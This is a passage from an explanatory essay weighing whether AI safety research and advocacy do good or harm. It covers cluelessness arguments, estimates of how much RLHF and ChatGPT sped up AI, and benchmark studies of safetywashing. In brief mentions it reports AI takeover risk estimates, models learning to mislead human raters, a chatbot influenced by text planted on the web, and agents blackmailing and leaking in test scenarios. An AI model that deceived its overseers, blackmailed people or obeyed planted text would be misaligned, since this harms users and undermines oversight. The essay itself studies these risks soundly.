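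Some readers doubted that there was a better option. They argued that if everyone worried about AI had stayed away, Google, Facebook and Nvidia would have carried on more slowly, and their leaders would have said nothing about the danger. Holding back also hurts the people who do it. In early 2023 Jan Kulveit's research group in Prague discussed how language models might improve if they had space to write out their thinking and better software around them, but kept quiet about these ideas because they would have advanced capabilities. The group got almost no credit for this, and over the next few years it had trouble keeping people and finding funding. Ngo accepts these drawbacks and expects a smaller community that rewards restraint to achieve more in the long run. The experience of Kulveit's group helps explain why so many researchers joined AI companies, but it doesn't show that they did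 good there.

Marks points to current AI systems as evidence that some safety work has helped. They could cause great havoc but mostly don't, and they write out much of their reasoning in words that people can monitor. He thinks safety work contributed to this, along with plenty of luck, while Ngo credits mostly luck. Marks hopes each generation of AI will be safe and useful enough to help secure the next, in which case small improvements to today's models matter. Ngo objects that developers have no reliable signal of how close a takeover is, so the plan could seem to be working until it failed.

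Marks compared himself to engineers in the First World War who improve weapons targeting to spare civilians, knowing that this also makes their army more effective. Ngo liked the comparison and extended it to a peace movement in 1905 whose members design weapons so precise that they set off a wave of new military investment. Their views still overlap. Marks thinks that people who want to improve the world should almost never work on speeding up a favoured AI company. He recommends jobs with outside evaluators, government institutes and company safety teams instead.

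### Political will as the scarce input

A related claim is that research is now less useful than governance advocacy, whether or not it does harm. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a July 2026 post by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, argues that companies and governments already know of many precautions they aren't taking. It quotes Buck Shlegeris of the nonprofit Redwood Research, who thinks about 40 fairly easy measures would probably remove much of the problem but now expects companies to adopt few of them. CeSIA's head accepts that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence reliably, and wants the political will to buy time for that research.

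The post cites several signs of neglect:

- American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.
- Of 97 senior European Commission meetings on AI in 2023, 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society.
- Of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, 518 mentioned "cyber" and one mentioned "takeover". (A broader search found that about 7% raised some concern about losing control of AI.)

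Its main estimate comes from Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood. He put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world carries on roughly as it is, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to put safety measures in place. Under a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown, he put it at about 7%, which he later raised to 19%. Even 19% implies the agreement would remove more than half of the risk.

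These numbers measure the value of an agreement, not of an additional advocate. If an extra campaign raised the chance of such an agreement by one percentage point, it would lower the expected risk by about a quarter of a percentage point (26 × 0.01). A campaign that reduced the chance by one point would raise the risk by the same amount. The author runs an organisation that does this kind of advocacy, and tells readers to discount the argument accordingly.

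The author responds briefly to fears of backfire by saying that AI policy is already partisan and the existing rules are already flawed. Both could still get worse. The author and the policy analyst Dean Ball, who fears that early laws will lock in bad rules, disagree mainly about the size of the danger. The author supposes that the chance of a takeover is close to 50%, which would make waiting look far more dangerous than a bad law. Ball thinks the danger is much lower.

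## The view that nobody can tell which side does good

Belrose expects a pause to do harm, and Nielsen thinks much alignment work has already done harm. Others in the field doubt that anyone can know whether either of them is right.

### Karnofsky and Clifton

Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, described his doubts in October 2025 in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. The host, Rob Wiblin, asked whether someone on a well-defined project could be about 60% sure of doing good, or only 51%. Karnofsky thought even 51% was too high. In his view, people tend to overestimate how reliably good their actions are, and the more side effects they learn about, the closer the figure comes to "50+ε%". (The Greek letter epsilon stands for a very small positive number.)

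Karnofsky thinks the chance that a policy effort does harm approaches 50%, because almost any policy leads to either more or less central control over AI. Central control makes it easier to restrain a dangerous system, but also easier for a few people to seize power. He sees the same problem in alignment research, because its results influence what governments do, and a researcher might even do net harm by annoying the wrong person.

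Even for a narrow technical project, it can be unclear whether the work does good or harm. Karnofsky is interested in protecting AI models against sabotage, partly because it helps even when only some companies manage it. If attackers had tampered with the models of seven companies out of ten, people would be very glad that the other three were safe. Wiblin mentioned a proposal in which the United States and China hold back from racing because each fears that the other has sabotaged its models. Better protection would remove that reason for restraint. Karnofsky answered that frightened governments might well race anyway, but said he didn't really know.

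He still thinks AI is probably the most important problem to work on. If a project has a 51% chance of doing some amount of good and a 49% chance of doing equal harm, its expected benefit is 2% of that amount (0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02). Two percent of an enormous benefit may be worth more than a small benefit that is certain.

Karnofsky also expects the field as a whole to do better than 51%, because some individual errors cancel out. Among 1,000 projects of equal size, each with an independent 51% chance of helping, the helpful ones would outnumber the rest about 73% of the time. With 10,000 projects, this rises to about 98%. Real projects are less independent. If the overhang argument is wrong, for example, everyone who relied on it made the same mistake.

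*Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* (2026), a post co-written by Luc Brinkman of Lens Academy, attributes to Karnofsky a figure he did not give, a 49% chance that his actions are making things worse. Wiblin's question had grouped harmless failures with harmful ones, and Wiblin thought most safety work would probably make no difference in the end.

The same post says that Jesse Clifton stepped down as head of the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2025 for similar reasons. Clifton's own explanation, published by the center, largely confirms this (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2025). The center tries to reduce "s-risks", which are risks of suffering on an enormous scale, including from advanced AI. Clifton had come to believe that nobody can tell whether such efforts raise or lower expected total suffering. He found it plausible that the same was true of efforts to improve total welfare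 in general.

The center's other conceptual researchers had reached a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not. The work continued under new leaders. Clifton stayed part-time and took a second part-time job making grants, mainly for animal welfare. He wasn't confident that animal welfare work avoided the problem either.

Clifton is more doubtful than Karnofsky, who puts the chance of doing good slightly above one half and so has a reason to continue. Clifton thinks the evidence doesn't support a judgment in either direction.

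### Simple and complex cluelessness

Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, argues that it is harmless in some cases and serious in others.

Suppose someone stops to help an old woman across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and which children they conceive. One of those children might have a descendant who becomes a murderous dictator. The actual effects won't cancel out, and Greaves points out that the total of many independent random effects tends to grow with their number. But the person has no reason to think that helping is more likely to produce a dictator than walking on, because every story in which helping does so has an equally plausible counterpart in which walking on does. The unknown effects therefore cancel in the expected impact, and the person can ignore them. Greaves calls this simple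 cluelessness.

In complex cluelessness, there are reasons to think an action's unforeseen effects will tend to be better than the alternative's, other reasons to think they will tend to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. The nets save children's lives, which probably also changes the size of the population for generations. There are serious arguments both that the world is overpopulated and that it is underpopulated. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so nobody can assume that they cancel out.

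AI safety work resembles the bednets case. A new alignment method might prevent an accident, but it might also give society less time to prepare for more powerful systems, and there is separate evidence for each possibility. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

### Imprecise probabilities

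One way to describe complex cluelessness is with imprecise probabilities, which replace a single estimate with a range of reasonable ones. Suppose a safety project will either work as planned, lowering the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points, or mainly speed up developers, raising the risk by three. If p is the probability that it works as planned, the expected change in risk is

−2p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 5p

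The project breaks even when p is 0.6. Suppose the evidence shows only that p lies between 0.5 and 0.8. At 0.5 the project raises the expected risk by half a point, and at 0.8 it lowers it by a full point.

Someone who insists on a single number might choose 0.65, the middle of the range, and go ahead with the project because at that value it would lower the risk by a quarter of a point. Someone else could choose 0.55 and refuse, because at that value the project would raise the risk by the same amount. Defenders of imprecise probabilities say that either choice is arbitrary, so a rational person should keep the whole range.

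It is then unclear what the person should do. Greaves considers a liberal rule that permits an action unless some alternative is better under every reasonable estimate. It permits both going ahead with the project and doing nothing. A stricter rule permits an action only if no alternative is better under any reasonable estimate. It forbids both, though the person must do one or the other. Greaves allows that sceptics of the whole approach may be right that a rational person should settle on a single estimate.

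### DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness

In the example above, someone has at least listed the two possible outcomes. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that people haven't thought of many of the consequences that matter and understand the others only vaguely.

DiGiovanni summarizes the argument in a piece also titled *Cluelessness* (2026). To prefer an action for the sake of everyone it could ever affect, a person would need some reason to expect that an ideal reasoner, able to add up all the consequences, would rate it higher. A person whose understanding of the consequences is too coarse has no such reason on balance. DiGiovanni thinks everyone's understanding is that coarse, and concludes that concern for the total good never justifies choosing one action over another.

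Part of the evidence is historical. *Why existing approaches to cause prioritization are not robust to unawareness*, also by DiGiovanni, refers to a track record of "sign-flipping considerations", meaning discoveries that made a seemingly good action look bad or the reverse. One example is early efforts to warn people about advanced AI, which presumably seemed clearly good at the time. If people overlooked such considerations in the past, they are probably overlooking some today.

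DiGiovanni argues that we can't assume the unknown benefits and harms cancel the way they do for the person at the roadside, because each new discovery is evidence about what remains undiscovered. Suppose a campaigner for the welfare of AI systems realises that hostile AIs could exploit public sympathy to take power. The campaigner should perhaps become more pessimistic about the effects nobody has thought of yet, but it is hard to say by how much. People also tend to notice considerations that interest them or that their friends discuss, which could skew the list in either direction. A commenter objected that anyone with information about a bias should correct for it. DiGiovanni answered that the information points in several directions, with no clear overall direction.

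DiGiovanni applies the argument to AI control, which is research on getting useful work safely out of AI systems that may be working against their developers. By DiGiovanni's "wild guesses", such research could lower the chance that rogue AI permanently takes over by as much as two percentage points, or raise it by as much as one. In two of the cases, the research lowers that chance by two points, but the total effect is good in one and bad in the other, where DiGiovanni assumes that a future under well-meaning humans would be worth less.

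The argument combines two doubts: whether safety work makes a takeover less likely, and whether preventing a takeover makes the whole future better. Karnofsky shares the second doubt and wonders whether some AIs might turn out to be better than humans. But people who are confident that a takeover would be a disaster can set that doubt aside. They only need to ask whether safety work reduces the risk of one, and evidence is more likely to help with that question.

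### Replies

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, doubt that estimates are so imprecise. They don't think any reasonable range would include an estimate as low as one life saved per $100,000 spent on reducing AI risk. DiGiovanni thinks they greatly understate how often such efforts could backfire. The disagreements between Belrose and Nielsen support DiGiovanni to some extent, since they show that informed people expect particular efforts to do more harm than good. But Greaves and MacAskill could still be right about money spent on carefully chosen projects.

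Critics have also asked for a clear historical case in which an action that seemed good came to seem bad. One set a demanding test, in which people were confident that an action was good, learned something new, and became equally confident that it was bad. Saving the young Hitler from drowning does not meet this test because it is a case of simple cluelessness. The critic also rejected the early warnings about AI as an example, guessing that most people involved had never been sure they were doing good.

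A closer case comes from a discussion of DiGiovanni's work. A commenter called donations to a shrimp welfare charity robustly beneficial in expectation. Some months later, the commenter no longer knew whether the charity's main project raised or lowered welfare, because its effects on tiny animals in the soil were uncertain. The commenter did not, however, become confident that the project was harmful. Without better cases, the historical record supports modesty about forecasts more than complete cluelessness.

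*Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* objects that, if the argument is right, people can't justify even learning more about which actions help, although learning is useful for almost any goal. DiGiovanni has argued that learning more might draw a person's attention to a plan that turns out worse than what they would otherwise have done. That could happen, but on this objection it is unclear why it would be likely enough to cancel the ordinary value of knowing more.

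Richard Ngo thinks people can act well without a forecast by following rules and instincts that have worked before. Someone can sensibly trust their disgust at certain foods without knowing why it evolved. In the same way, Ngo argues, an instinct for honesty will probably help humanity cooperate and avoid conflict, even if nobody can trace the consequences. DiGiovanni replied that these instincts evolved in small groups, where people could see the harm their mistakes caused, and that nobody gets such feedback about the far future. DiGiovanni also pointed to Ngo's own account of how AI safety work had backfired. Ngo thinks the movement can learn from those failures, and that better rules of conduct could have prevented many of them.

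The two views agree on more than this exchange suggests. DiGiovanni accepts honesty and compassion as guides in their own right, and denies only that anyone can justify them by their total consequences. Both views lead to the same advice for a person deciding whether to mislead a lawmaker or an employer.

In August 2026 an online forum held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. It drew 76 essays, none of which significantly changed the judges' minds (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). This is weak evidence that the argument is sound, because DiGiovanni and Clifton were two of the three judges. One of the second-placed essays, by Magnus Vinding, proposed that an action can be better to a degree even when some reasonable estimates count against it. Vinding calculates this degree by dividing the difference between the midpoints of the two options' ranges by the sum of their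 half-widths. In the example above, the project lowers the risk by between −0.5 and 1 point, so the midpoint is 0.25 and the half-width is 0.75. Doing nothing scores exactly zero, so the project is better to a degree of one third. A judge objected that the ends of real ranges are too fuzzy for such a calculation.

### What this implies for the comparison

If nobody can tell whether either kind of work does good or harm, neither side has an advantage. That doesn't mean the two are tied, because a small extra benefit would break a tie but often wouldn't resolve this uncertainty. If the project in the example lowered the risk by a further 0.1 points in every case, its effect would range from a 0.4-point rise in risk to a 1.1-point fall, so it could still do good or harm.

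One of the competition's judges described almost exactly the choice between the two sides. The judge said that staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be the best thing a person can do under one reasonable set of estimates and a terrible choice under another, in which case the person should leave and campaign for a pause.

One side could still come out ahead if its effects were more local or better understood. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin suggested judging work by how it looks in 20 to 50 years, and gave research on alignment, interpretability and security odds of about 60/40 on that basis. Karnofsky agreed that such odds are more reasonable when the aim is smaller. Wiblin's examples were all technical, but some governance work also has modest aims, such as requiring companies to disclose what their internal systems can do.

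Advocacy for strong central control is harder to judge. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member whom *Quotes* cites, says that having only a few AI companies would make regulation easier but would leave a very powerful technology in very few hands. Wiblin noted in the same discussion that informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 0.1% to 50%. A policy that halved that chance but raised the risk of dictatorship by one percentage point would prevent 25 points of catastrophic risk if the chance were 50%, but only 0.05 points if it were 0.1%.

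This view favours narrow efforts over sweeping ones more than it favours research over advocacy. Research on a widely used training method can also have sweeping effects if it changes how fast the whole industry moves. We can partly judge whether it does from what has already happened, without forecasting the entire future.

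## How much did RLHF and ChatGPT speed up AI?

RLHF is the usual example of safety research that backfired. Researchers developed it partly to make AI safer, and OpenAI then used it to train ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in November 2022. In early 2023, Paul Christiano and one of his critics each estimated how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of ChatGPT's release. Their estimates ranged from one week to sixteen. Both were guessing, but they disagreed partly about things that somebody could measure, such as how much RLHF improved the product.

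### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

In their 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues cited experiments in learning from human feedback going back to 2009, and wrote that their algorithm took the same basic approach as one from 2012. They scaled up that approach so that it could train large neural networks to play Atari games while people judged less than 1% of what the program did. Besides making AI safer, they hoped to increase the reach of machine learning.

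Christiano saw the method as groundwork for harder problems, such as judging an AI's answer to a question too difficult for any one person. In mid-2017 he tried a version on a language model, with disappointing results. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around the same time, and in 2018 he started a larger team to train language models this way. The team finished its first project in 2019. A follow-up on summarising text went well enough that Christiano considered the method ready for commercial use, and some of the team began applying it to OpenAI's products. This work led to InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that Ouyang and colleagues described in 2022.

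Ouyang and colleagues presented InstructGPT as alignment research, and argued that work on a product with real customers shows which alignment techniques succeed. Training the largest InstructGPT model took about 1.6% as much computing as training GPT-3, yet it helped customers more than a hundredfold increase in model size would have. They concluded that, for those customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was better value than training larger models. A safety method that improves a product this much with so little computing has a large capability spillover.

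The safety case was thinner for the last two steps, WebGPT and ChatGPT. The argument for WebGPT, which could browse the internet, was that looking things up would make models more honest. Leo Gao, who worked on reinforcement learning at OpenAI, recalls telling the people involved that this was a poor justification. According to *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo's history of the period, a researcher on the team described ChatGPT as "WebGPT minus the Web". The question-and-answer format and RLHF training were already in place, and OpenAI left out the browsing, which was unreliable. Ngo doesn't clearly remember anyone defending ChatGPT's release on safety grounds. He supposes the team thought someone else would release a chatbot if they didn't.

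RLHF also needed a strong language model to work on. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, pushed to build GPT-2 and GPT-3 at ever larger scale, partly on the grounds that alignment research needed more capable models. Ngo believes Christiano opposed this inside the company. Christiano thinks critics have a better case against safety-minded people helping to train language models than against RLHF.

### What InstructGPT beat

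Christiano's defence depends partly on the claim that OpenAI could have made ChatGPT with supervised fine-tuning instead of RLHF. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good answers written by people. He wrote that it "works nearly as well", and that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on good conversations.

*What just happened?* calls this suspect because people preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Ngo mistakenly adds in brackets that the larger model had gone through supervised fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the smaller model beat GPT-3 without fine-tuning, even when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. The mistake probably comes from a chart that uses a supervised 175-billion-parameter model as the baseline, scoring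 every model by how often people preferred its answers to the baseline's.

The mistake matters because InstructGPT went through supervised fine-tuning before RLHF, so a win over plain GPT-3 reflects both steps and can't show how much RLHF added. The same researchers ran more useful comparisons between the largest InstructGPT model and several versions of GPT-3 of the same size, with margins of error of two to four percentage points.

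| Opponent | How often people preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| Plain GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on the contractors' own answers | 73% |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on public collections of language tasks | 78% and 79% |

RLHF made a clear difference, winning nearly three in four comparisons against the best supervised model. The formula that links reward scores to preferences gives a rough estimate of how much RLHF contributed to the total improvement over plain GPT-3. The RLHF model's 85% preference rate over plain GPT-3 corresponds to a lead of 1.7 points, and its 73% rate over the supervised model corresponds to a lead of 1.0. Supervised fine-tuning therefore supplied about 0.7 points of the improvement, and RLHF supplied the other 1.0. This split is only approximate, since the same arithmetic puts GPT-3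 with worked examples slightly ahead of the supervised model, whereas Ouyang and colleagues ranked it behind.

These figures count against "nearly as well", at least for the everyday requests that OpenAI's customers were sending. Christiano could answer that the supervised model had learned from only about 13,000 prompts, and that a larger set of well-written conversations might have closed some of the gap. The evaluation may also have flattered RLHF, since contractors who judged the answers had supplied the training data too. Ngo accepted in the comments that this could bring the hundredfold figure down a long way. But Ouyang and colleagues repeated the test with contractors who had played no part in the training, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often. (These contractors came from the same agencies, so they don't tell us much about the general public.)

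One commenter on Christiano's defence suggested that RLHF helps more with avoiding terrible answers than with giving good ones. Avoiding terrible answers may have mattered more to ChatGPT's success than average quality, because earlier chatbots had embarrassed their makers. The InstructGPT results don't support the commenter's suggestion. On a test of offensive language, the supervised model was the least toxic of the three compared, though possibly because its answers were very short or garbled. When told to be offensive, InstructGPT was much more offensive than GPT-3. Its makers had put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness during training, and planned to teach later versions to refuse some requests. RLHF may therefore have done more to help ChatGPT avoid terrible answers than it did for InstructGPT.

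Critics of Christiano also point to Sydney, Microsoft's unhinged Bing chatbot. Ngo's statement that Sydney had no RLHF training began as a guess by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, and nobody in either discussion confirmed it. Even if Gwern was right, Sydney also differed from ChatGPT because it could search the web, where some users tried to plant text to influence it. Another commenter thought Microsoft had trained it badly, because it repeated itself in a way that earlier models without RLHF, including Google's LaMDA, did not. So Sydney is weak evidence about what a competent team could have done with supervised fine-tuning.

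### How Christiano and Habryka reached their figures

Christiano first estimated the effect of his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He guessed that he was among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, but not the top ten, and that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent. Three-tenths of a percent of four years is about four days, which fits his estimate that powerful AI would arrive "a few days" sooner.

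Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought this missed the main effect. In his view, ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, mostly thanks to RLHF. Christiano found the figure unreasonable, so Habryka explained it:

- total investment in AI in 2023 was somewhere between $200 billion and $500 billion, including spending inside large companies;
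- such investment varies by about half from year to year, and about half of that variation depends on which products succeed;
- this leaves $50 billion to $125 billion for products to explain, of which $10 billion is between 8% and 20%.

Habryka thought that was a fair share for the most successful AI product so far. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its launch, making it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. Habryka raised an earlier estimate of its impact by half because of this news.

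Christiano had objected that OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, better chips and several other causes could claim equally large shares, and that together they would explain far more variation than there was. He later conceded that the sums are more forgiving than this. When causes are independent, some push investment up while others push it down, and their typical combined effect grows with the square root of their number. A hundred causes that each move investment by $10 billion produce a typical swing of

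√(100 × 10²) = $100 billion

rather than $1,000 billion. Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was defining investment, he was happy to accept $10 billion, or 2–5% of the total.

They still disagreed about how much the extra investment sped up AI. Christiano guessed that raising total investment by 2–5% would bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Allowing for ChatGPT's other effects, he thought not releasing it would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks.

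Habryka estimated the speedup at eight to sixteen weeks. He thought money drawn in by ChatGPT would go more directly toward powerful AI than most AI spending does, and would therefore count for three to five times as much. Multiplying Christiano's estimate of one or two weeks by that factor gives three to ten weeks. Habryka then allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. He also worried that Google and Microsoft would be less careful than the existing AI companies and would make regulation harder.

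Both ranges estimate the effect of ChatGPT's release, and RLHF is responsible for only part of that effect. Habryka gave RLHF at least half the credit, which implies a speedup of at least four to eight weeks. Christiano gave it much less. He thought ChatGPT became popular because it was free and easy to use, and because the public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. The underlying model had also improved a good deal by then. OpenAI had offered supervised models to software developers well before ChatGPT, and they caused much less excitement. But those models also lacked a free chat page, so their reception doesn't show whether RLHF or easy access made ChatGPT popular.

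### Would it have happened anyway?

The effect of the early research also depends on how soon somebody else would have done it. Christiano was sure that RLHF would have come eventually. He argued that his team worked on it before it had much commercial value, and that companies would have developed it once it did. If he was right, the early work gave safety researchers several extra years with the method and benefited the industry very little.

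Habryka replied that Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI, was the only company focused on capabilities that had built its own RLHF system by the time ChatGPT came out. He overlooked Sparrow, DeepMind's 2022 RLHF chatbot. But Irving, who led it, had also come from OpenAI, so Sparrow is weak evidence that others would have developed the method independently. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had expected the method to fail because it seemed too easy. According to *What just happened?*, he later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

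Anthropic also seems to have had a usable chatbot before ChatGPT and to have held it back for fear of speeding up the race. The main evidence is an interview with Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has an obvious interest in the story. If the account is true, ChatGPT was replaceable in the sense that at least two other companies could have released something similar within months. But all three companies had learned the method from the same small circle of safety-minded researchers. The whole circle might have delayed chatbots considerably by holding back together, though one of them could have changed little alone. Ngo calls this a "colossal coordination failure".

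It is hard to say how long the delay would have been. According to Ouyang and colleagues' survey of earlier work, other researchers had used human feedback to train systems for dialogue, translation and story-writing by 2020, which suggests that someone would eventually have combined feedback with a large language model. Since ChatGPT, researchers have found simpler ways to use the same kind of data. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting language models to new languages, mentions three from 2023 and 2024. One, Direct Preference Optimization, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly so that it favours the answers people preferred. Another needs only a judgment of whether each answer is desirable. These methods show how quickly the field moved once it had attracted wide attention, but their inventors already had InstructGPT as an example.

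Conjecture, an AI safety company, thought Christiano was too relaxed about speeding up AI. Its *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) argued that good ideas can go unused for a long time when few people are looking for them. For example, only a small circle of people around the text game AI Dungeon knew for years that language models do better when they reason step by step. Once the technique became widely known, companies began training models to use it. Conjecture also warned that if every alignment researcher excused a small acceleration because others would soon cause it anyway, the accelerations would quickly add up.

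Conjecture's further claim, that a small early gain has large later effects because progress is exponential, is less convincing. Suppose that AI's abilities double every year, and that a discovery makes them 5% greater at a stroke. Every later milestone then arrives

log₂(1.05) ≈ 0.07 years

sooner, which is just under four weeks. The answer is the same whether the discovery comes in 2017 or 2027. The gap in abilities keeps widening, but the gap in time stays fixed. An early push does lasting damage only if it raises the rate of growth itself, for instance by drawing in companies that go on spending heavily for years.

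ChatGPT may have set off the boom in AI investment. *What just happened?* quotes a report that five technology companies now spend more on capital projects than the whole world invests in producing oil and natural gas. This is far more money than Christiano and Habryka were arguing about, but most of it came after later and much stronger models, which investors would have noticed anyway. Christiano expected that GPT-4 would have gotten people's attention if ChatGPT had not. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, about fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have set off the same boom on its own, ChatGPT brought powerful AI forward by at most about fifteen weeks, which is close to the top of Habryka's range. This limit doesn't hold if the boom would have been smaller without ChatGPT, or if OpenAI would have released GPT-4 later.

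Estimates for the safety community as a whole are much larger. One commenter on Ngo's essay, who was defending the community, thought the community had sped up AI by at most two to four years, including through the push to build larger language models. For RLHF and ChatGPT alone, the evidence suggests a speedup of weeks or a few months. A longer delay would have been possible only if everyone in Christiano's circle had avoided RLHF.

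### The benefits Christiano claims

Christiano thinks the benefits of the research outweighed this harm. He says that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to considered it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments, so they weren't interested in what might go wrong with it. Once RLHF worked, researchers could study its failures in real systems, such as models that learn to mislead the people judging them. RLHF's success also showed that some earlier alignment research was unnecessary, because it was needed only if learning from people took far too much of their time.

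He also wanted to build on RLHF. In one proposal, called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a person can judge an answer they couldn't have checked alone. Debate needs the same training methods as RLHF because it also trains AI on human judgments. Sam Marks, the Anthropic researcher, agrees that RLHF was the right place to start. He argues that without a simple method to compare against, researchers couldn't tell whether improvements came from debate itself or just from human feedback.

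This plan went more slowly than Christiano had hoped. He had expected debate and similar methods to produce interesting results with one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but found they needed models about 100 times larger. He considers this the best argument that his work achieved little, since researchers could have left RLHF to others and spent those years on problems suited to small models. Ngo is harsher and writes that "to a first approximation, this next thing never came". In his account, Anthropic instead had AI systems do more and more of the judging.

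Some of the early work did produce useful safety knowledge. The summarisation project measured how quality falls when a model trains too hard against an imperfect reward model. Eliezer Yudkowsky praised the project's RLHF paper because the team had expected this failure and then measured it, which he called unprecedented at the time.

Christiano also rejects the complaint that RLHF hides problems by making models look well behaved. He points out that researchers can still train models without it, and that companies that couldn't use it would have covered up the same faults in cruder ways. But he doesn't think all research on RLHF is good, and he wants researchers to show that each project addresses an important failure. He thinks the time lost by bringing ChatGPT's wake-up call forward by a week mattered little, because few people were working to reduce AI risk in 2018. He adds the overhang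 argument, that holding RLHF back would have led to a more sudden jump later.

### What would settle the dispute

The argument about the product is the easiest to test. OpenAI could take the model underneath the original ChatGPT, train one copy on good conversations alone and another with RLHF, and offer both through the same chat page. It could then measure which one ordinary users kept coming back to and which one hostile testers could more easily provoke into saying something scandalous. If the copy trained without RLHF did about as well on both counts, Christiano would be right that RLHF mattered little to ChatGPT's success. If users soon gave up on that copy, most of Habryka's argument would hold.

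Researchers could answer much of the rest from company records. The budgets that Google and Microsoft approved between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 would show how much new spending ChatGPT caused before the stronger model could have had the same effect. Research plans from 2021 and 2022 would show whether any team without former OpenAI staff was about to train a chatbot on human preferences. If one was six months away, that would support Christiano's view that the method was coming anyway.

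The benefits are harder to check. Someone would have to go through each later safety result and work out whether it depended on having RLHF by 2019, or whether researchers could have reached it just as soon by starting from a commercial version in 2022 or 2023. Christiano's defence holds only if a good number of them depended on having RLHF early.

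## Does today's safety research also make AI more capable?

RLHF may not be typical of safety research. People rate competent answers highly, so training a model on their ratings was likely to make it a better product. Interpretability researchers and evaluators aren't trying to please customers, though their work could still speed up AI development less directly.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

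Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether the models that did well on safety tests were simply the more capable ones. They collected the results of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. A statistical method called principal component analysis then found the weighted sum of the twelve results along which the models differed most:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

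Each z is a model's result on one test, rescaled so that the average model gets zero, and each w is that test's weight. This one number captured about 71% of the variation among the models. The researchers then compared the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another.

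| What the safety benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Answers that people or AI judges prefer (two benchmarks) | 0.62 and 0.79 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Right answers to questions used in oversight experiments (two benchmarks) | 0.78 and 0.89 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (three benchmarks) | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Not echoing the user's opinions | −0.67 |
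| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks (three benchmarks) | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. A company could therefore train a larger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety, a practice they call safetywashing.

These correlations don't show that safety research makes AI more capable. They show that more capable models get higher scores on some safety tests, which is the reverse. Models trained with more computing power usually knew more about everything, including ethics, but a researcher who taught one of them ethics wouldn't necessarily improve its mathematics. The low correlations can't rule out spillover either. Better resistance to jailbreaks might add nothing to a model's abilities and still persuade a company to release it. (With only 26 models, a correlation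 as weak as −0.28 could also be chance.)

Whether a safety property appears to track capability also depends heavily on how it is measured. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. Across chat models, one measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while another had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score also rewards a model for being right, so a more accurate model does better on it even if it is no better calibrated. Measuring spillover directly would require applying a safety method to one model and testing its capabilities before and after. The InstructGPT comparisons came close to this.

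Later studies found similar links in newer models. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Scores on ethics and bias tests correlated more strongly with capability than with one another. More capable models did worse on tests of privacy and unsafe behavior. These patterns held for models released before and after October 2024, but the researchers note that their method doesn't explain what causes them.

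Other studies found weaker links. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models lean toward dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's safety and its popularity with users. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents. More capable models completed more of the retail tasks in one test (a correlation of 0.60) but were less likely to avoid blackmail and leaking in fictional scenarios (−0.44). The second correlation shrank to −0.16 in a larger set of models. An apparent trade-off between two safety tests across seven models (−0.64) also disappeared when the researchers looked at 18 (0.02).

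Safety may not be a single quality that these tests can measure. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses Ren and colleagues' data and reports that the benchmarks least correlated with capability mostly don't correlate with one another, except for the three on jailbreaks.

### The negative alignment tax

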